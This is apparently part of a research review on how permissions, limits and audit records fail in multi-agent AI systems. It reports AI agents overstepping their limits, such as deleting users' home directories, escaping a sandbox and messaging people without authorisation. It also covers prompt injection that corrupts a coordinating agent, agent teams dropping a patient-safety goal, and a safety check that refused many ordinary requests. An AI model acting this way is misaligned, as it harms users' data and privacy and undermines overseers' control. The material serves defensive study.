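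In a further test, misleading text reached the coordinating agent before it wrote the list. Unsafe decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. In every one of these cases, the wrong list carried a valid signature. Both the record and the limit failed because the software enforced requirements that the user hadn't set.

An additional check before signing blocked all of these cases, but the attacks followed fixed templates that the researchers had used to design the check. The check also refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of ordinary requests, depending on the model. Having Alice confirm the list herself might work better when there are only a few rules.

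### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Some limits apply to a finished product rather than to any one agent's part of it. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues used five of Anthropic's Claude models to investigate why.

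In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, the program had to treat at least 27 people, so the lowest possible average cost was

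$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = \$1{,}445.$$

The researchers designed the two goals to be incompatible and measured which one the agents gave up. In a second task, recommending news articles, a limit on misinformation conflicted with a target for page views.

The standard team had eight coders and a manager who split the job into eight parts. On the sepsis task, its programs caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent's did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. These gaps were a poor guide to those on the news task, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

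Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. They used a language model to check the sepsis transcripts for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams tested less, and when their agents did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or say that another agent should deal with it.

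Across all five models, single agents caught 24.1 points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the gap was 3.9 points, so the behaviours account statistically for

$$\frac{24.1 - 3.9}{24.1} \approx 84\%$$

of it. That fits their explanation well but doesn't prove it, because they observed the behaviours instead of assigning them at random. On the news task the same calculation explained only 16% of the gap, and even that could have been chance.

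They also tried changing how the teams worked. The table shows the average change in safety score, in percentage points, compared with the standard team:

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Name one coder as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Have the manager write a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Do both | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Use a single agent instead | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the complete program and could change any coder's work. That made a large difference on the sepsis task, but the 1.5-point gain on the news task could easily be due to chance. Doing both was the most reliable option. Having agents review one another's code didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

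The transcripts were an adequate record because they showed who had noticed a problem and what they did about it. The limit failed because it wasn't part of any agent's assignment. The fix was to give one agent a broader assignment than the others, although narrow assignments are usually good security practice.

### Files deleted by a coding agent

In July 2026 several people reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files they hadn't asked it to touch. One was the developer Joey Kudish, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Kudish said the model finished the task correctly, then began an unrequested cleanup and passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting files from his home directory. He recovered them from backups.

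Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* covers the reply from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. Sottiaux said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model would try to set up a temporary directory by changing `HOME`, the environment variable programs use to find a user's files, and then delete the real home directory by mistake.

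This explanation may not cover every report, and eWeek notes that nobody had confirmed a single flaw behind them all. But an AI agent clearly took the decisive step in the cases Sottiaux describes. Xu and colleagues cite the incident as an example of access that the user's request had never authorised. But the settings had authorised it, and the operating system could not detect that the request was narrower. A sandbox that confined changes to the project's own folder would have stopped the deletion whatever path the subagent received.

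Kudish could identify the hand-off that went wrong, so the record seems to have been reliable, at least in his case. Identifying the hand-off was little help by itself to anyone without a backup.

Someone who notices such a mistake in progress also needs a way to stop all the agents involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that subagents may keep running after the agent that started them is shut down, as Unix processes can after their parent exits. It recommends that interrupting a parent agent also interrupt everything below it.

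### Authority that nobody delegated

An agent can also gain authority that no one gave it. Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester saw one of its models, Mythos 5.1, exploit a vulnerability in a sandbox to read files outside it, and rated the incident as low severity. The sandbox failed to contain the model, but someone was monitoring it and the exploit showed up in the record.

People can misuse an agent's or a tool's authority in a similar way. In August 2025, intruders used stolen OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, a Salesloft chat product, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. The customers had connected Drift so that it could work with their sales records, and the tokens gave the intruders the same access. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens in response. People, rather than an AI agent, took the decisive step in this case. The limit failed because the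 tokens allowed far more than any single chat needed, and the record was misleading because Salesforce's systems would have attributed the activity to Drift.

### Permitted actions that add up to something nobody approved

In each of these cases, someone could in principle identify a wrong action. This is harder when every action is permitted and the problem comes from combining them.

*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes an assistant with permanent access to a calendar, email and a messaging tool. A user asks it to find free meeting times using only the calendar, without reading messages or contacting anyone. The assistant reads the calendar, searches the email for background, infers that two meetings conflict, and sends a message to reschedule one. The services allow each action because the assistant's permanent access covers it.

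*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization drift" for cases in which each step looks reasonable but the steps together exceed what was authorized. The drift can involve time as well as data and tools, for instance when an agent leaves a scheduled job running after a one-off task.

The proposed remedy for the calendar case is to compare each call with the original task before the call takes effect. This check would stop the assistant at the email search, before it reached the message. The check resembles the more successful repair in *MasDrift* and works because one identifiable step falls outside the task.

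Surapani and colleagues describe a harder version, which they call aggregation inference. Every step can be within the task, yet the agent still learns something nobody meant to disclose. For example, an assistant allowed to read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts could work out a private relationship that no single source reveals.

They compare this to an old problem with databases. Suppose a company lets an agent look up average salaries but not individual ones. The average for a team of ten is $60,000, and the average for the nine members other than Alice is $58,000. Alice's salary is then

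$$10 \times 60{,}000 - 9 \times 58{,}000 = \$78{,}000.$$

Neither answer discloses it alone. A quota doesn't solve this, because information doesn't add up the way money or memory does. If $X$ is a secret, $o_1$ and $o_2$ are two answers, and $I$ measures how much the answers reveal about the secret, it is possible that

$$I(X; o_1, o_2) > I(X; o_1) + I(X; o_2).$$

A system could therefore limit what each answer reveals and still let the pair reveal far more than the two limits combined.

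Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms with seven requirements for controlling agents. A limit on combined information was the only requirement that no family met more than partially. Two families, information-flow control and provenance tokens, met it partially. They can show which sources contributed to a result, but not what the result reveals. The review also found no such limit in its three example systems, which included Amazon's platform for building agents.

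The ratings cover only the reviewed literature, so they don't rule out a solution. But the paper argues that stronger versions of the existing tools won't be enough, because a system would have to reason about a whole sequence of actions and compare the result with the user's original request. That request is usually an ordinary sentence that doesn't specify precisely what the agent may conclude from the data.

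Partial measures include limiting the number of queries, restricting data to a stated purpose, and asking a person to approve sensitive conclusions. They all make the agent less useful, because people give it several sources so that it will combine them. No limit yet fully prevents these violations, and Surapani and colleagues say that people can detect them only by auditing the record afterwards. The auditor would have to notice that a series of entries, each of them permitted, had together disclosed too much.
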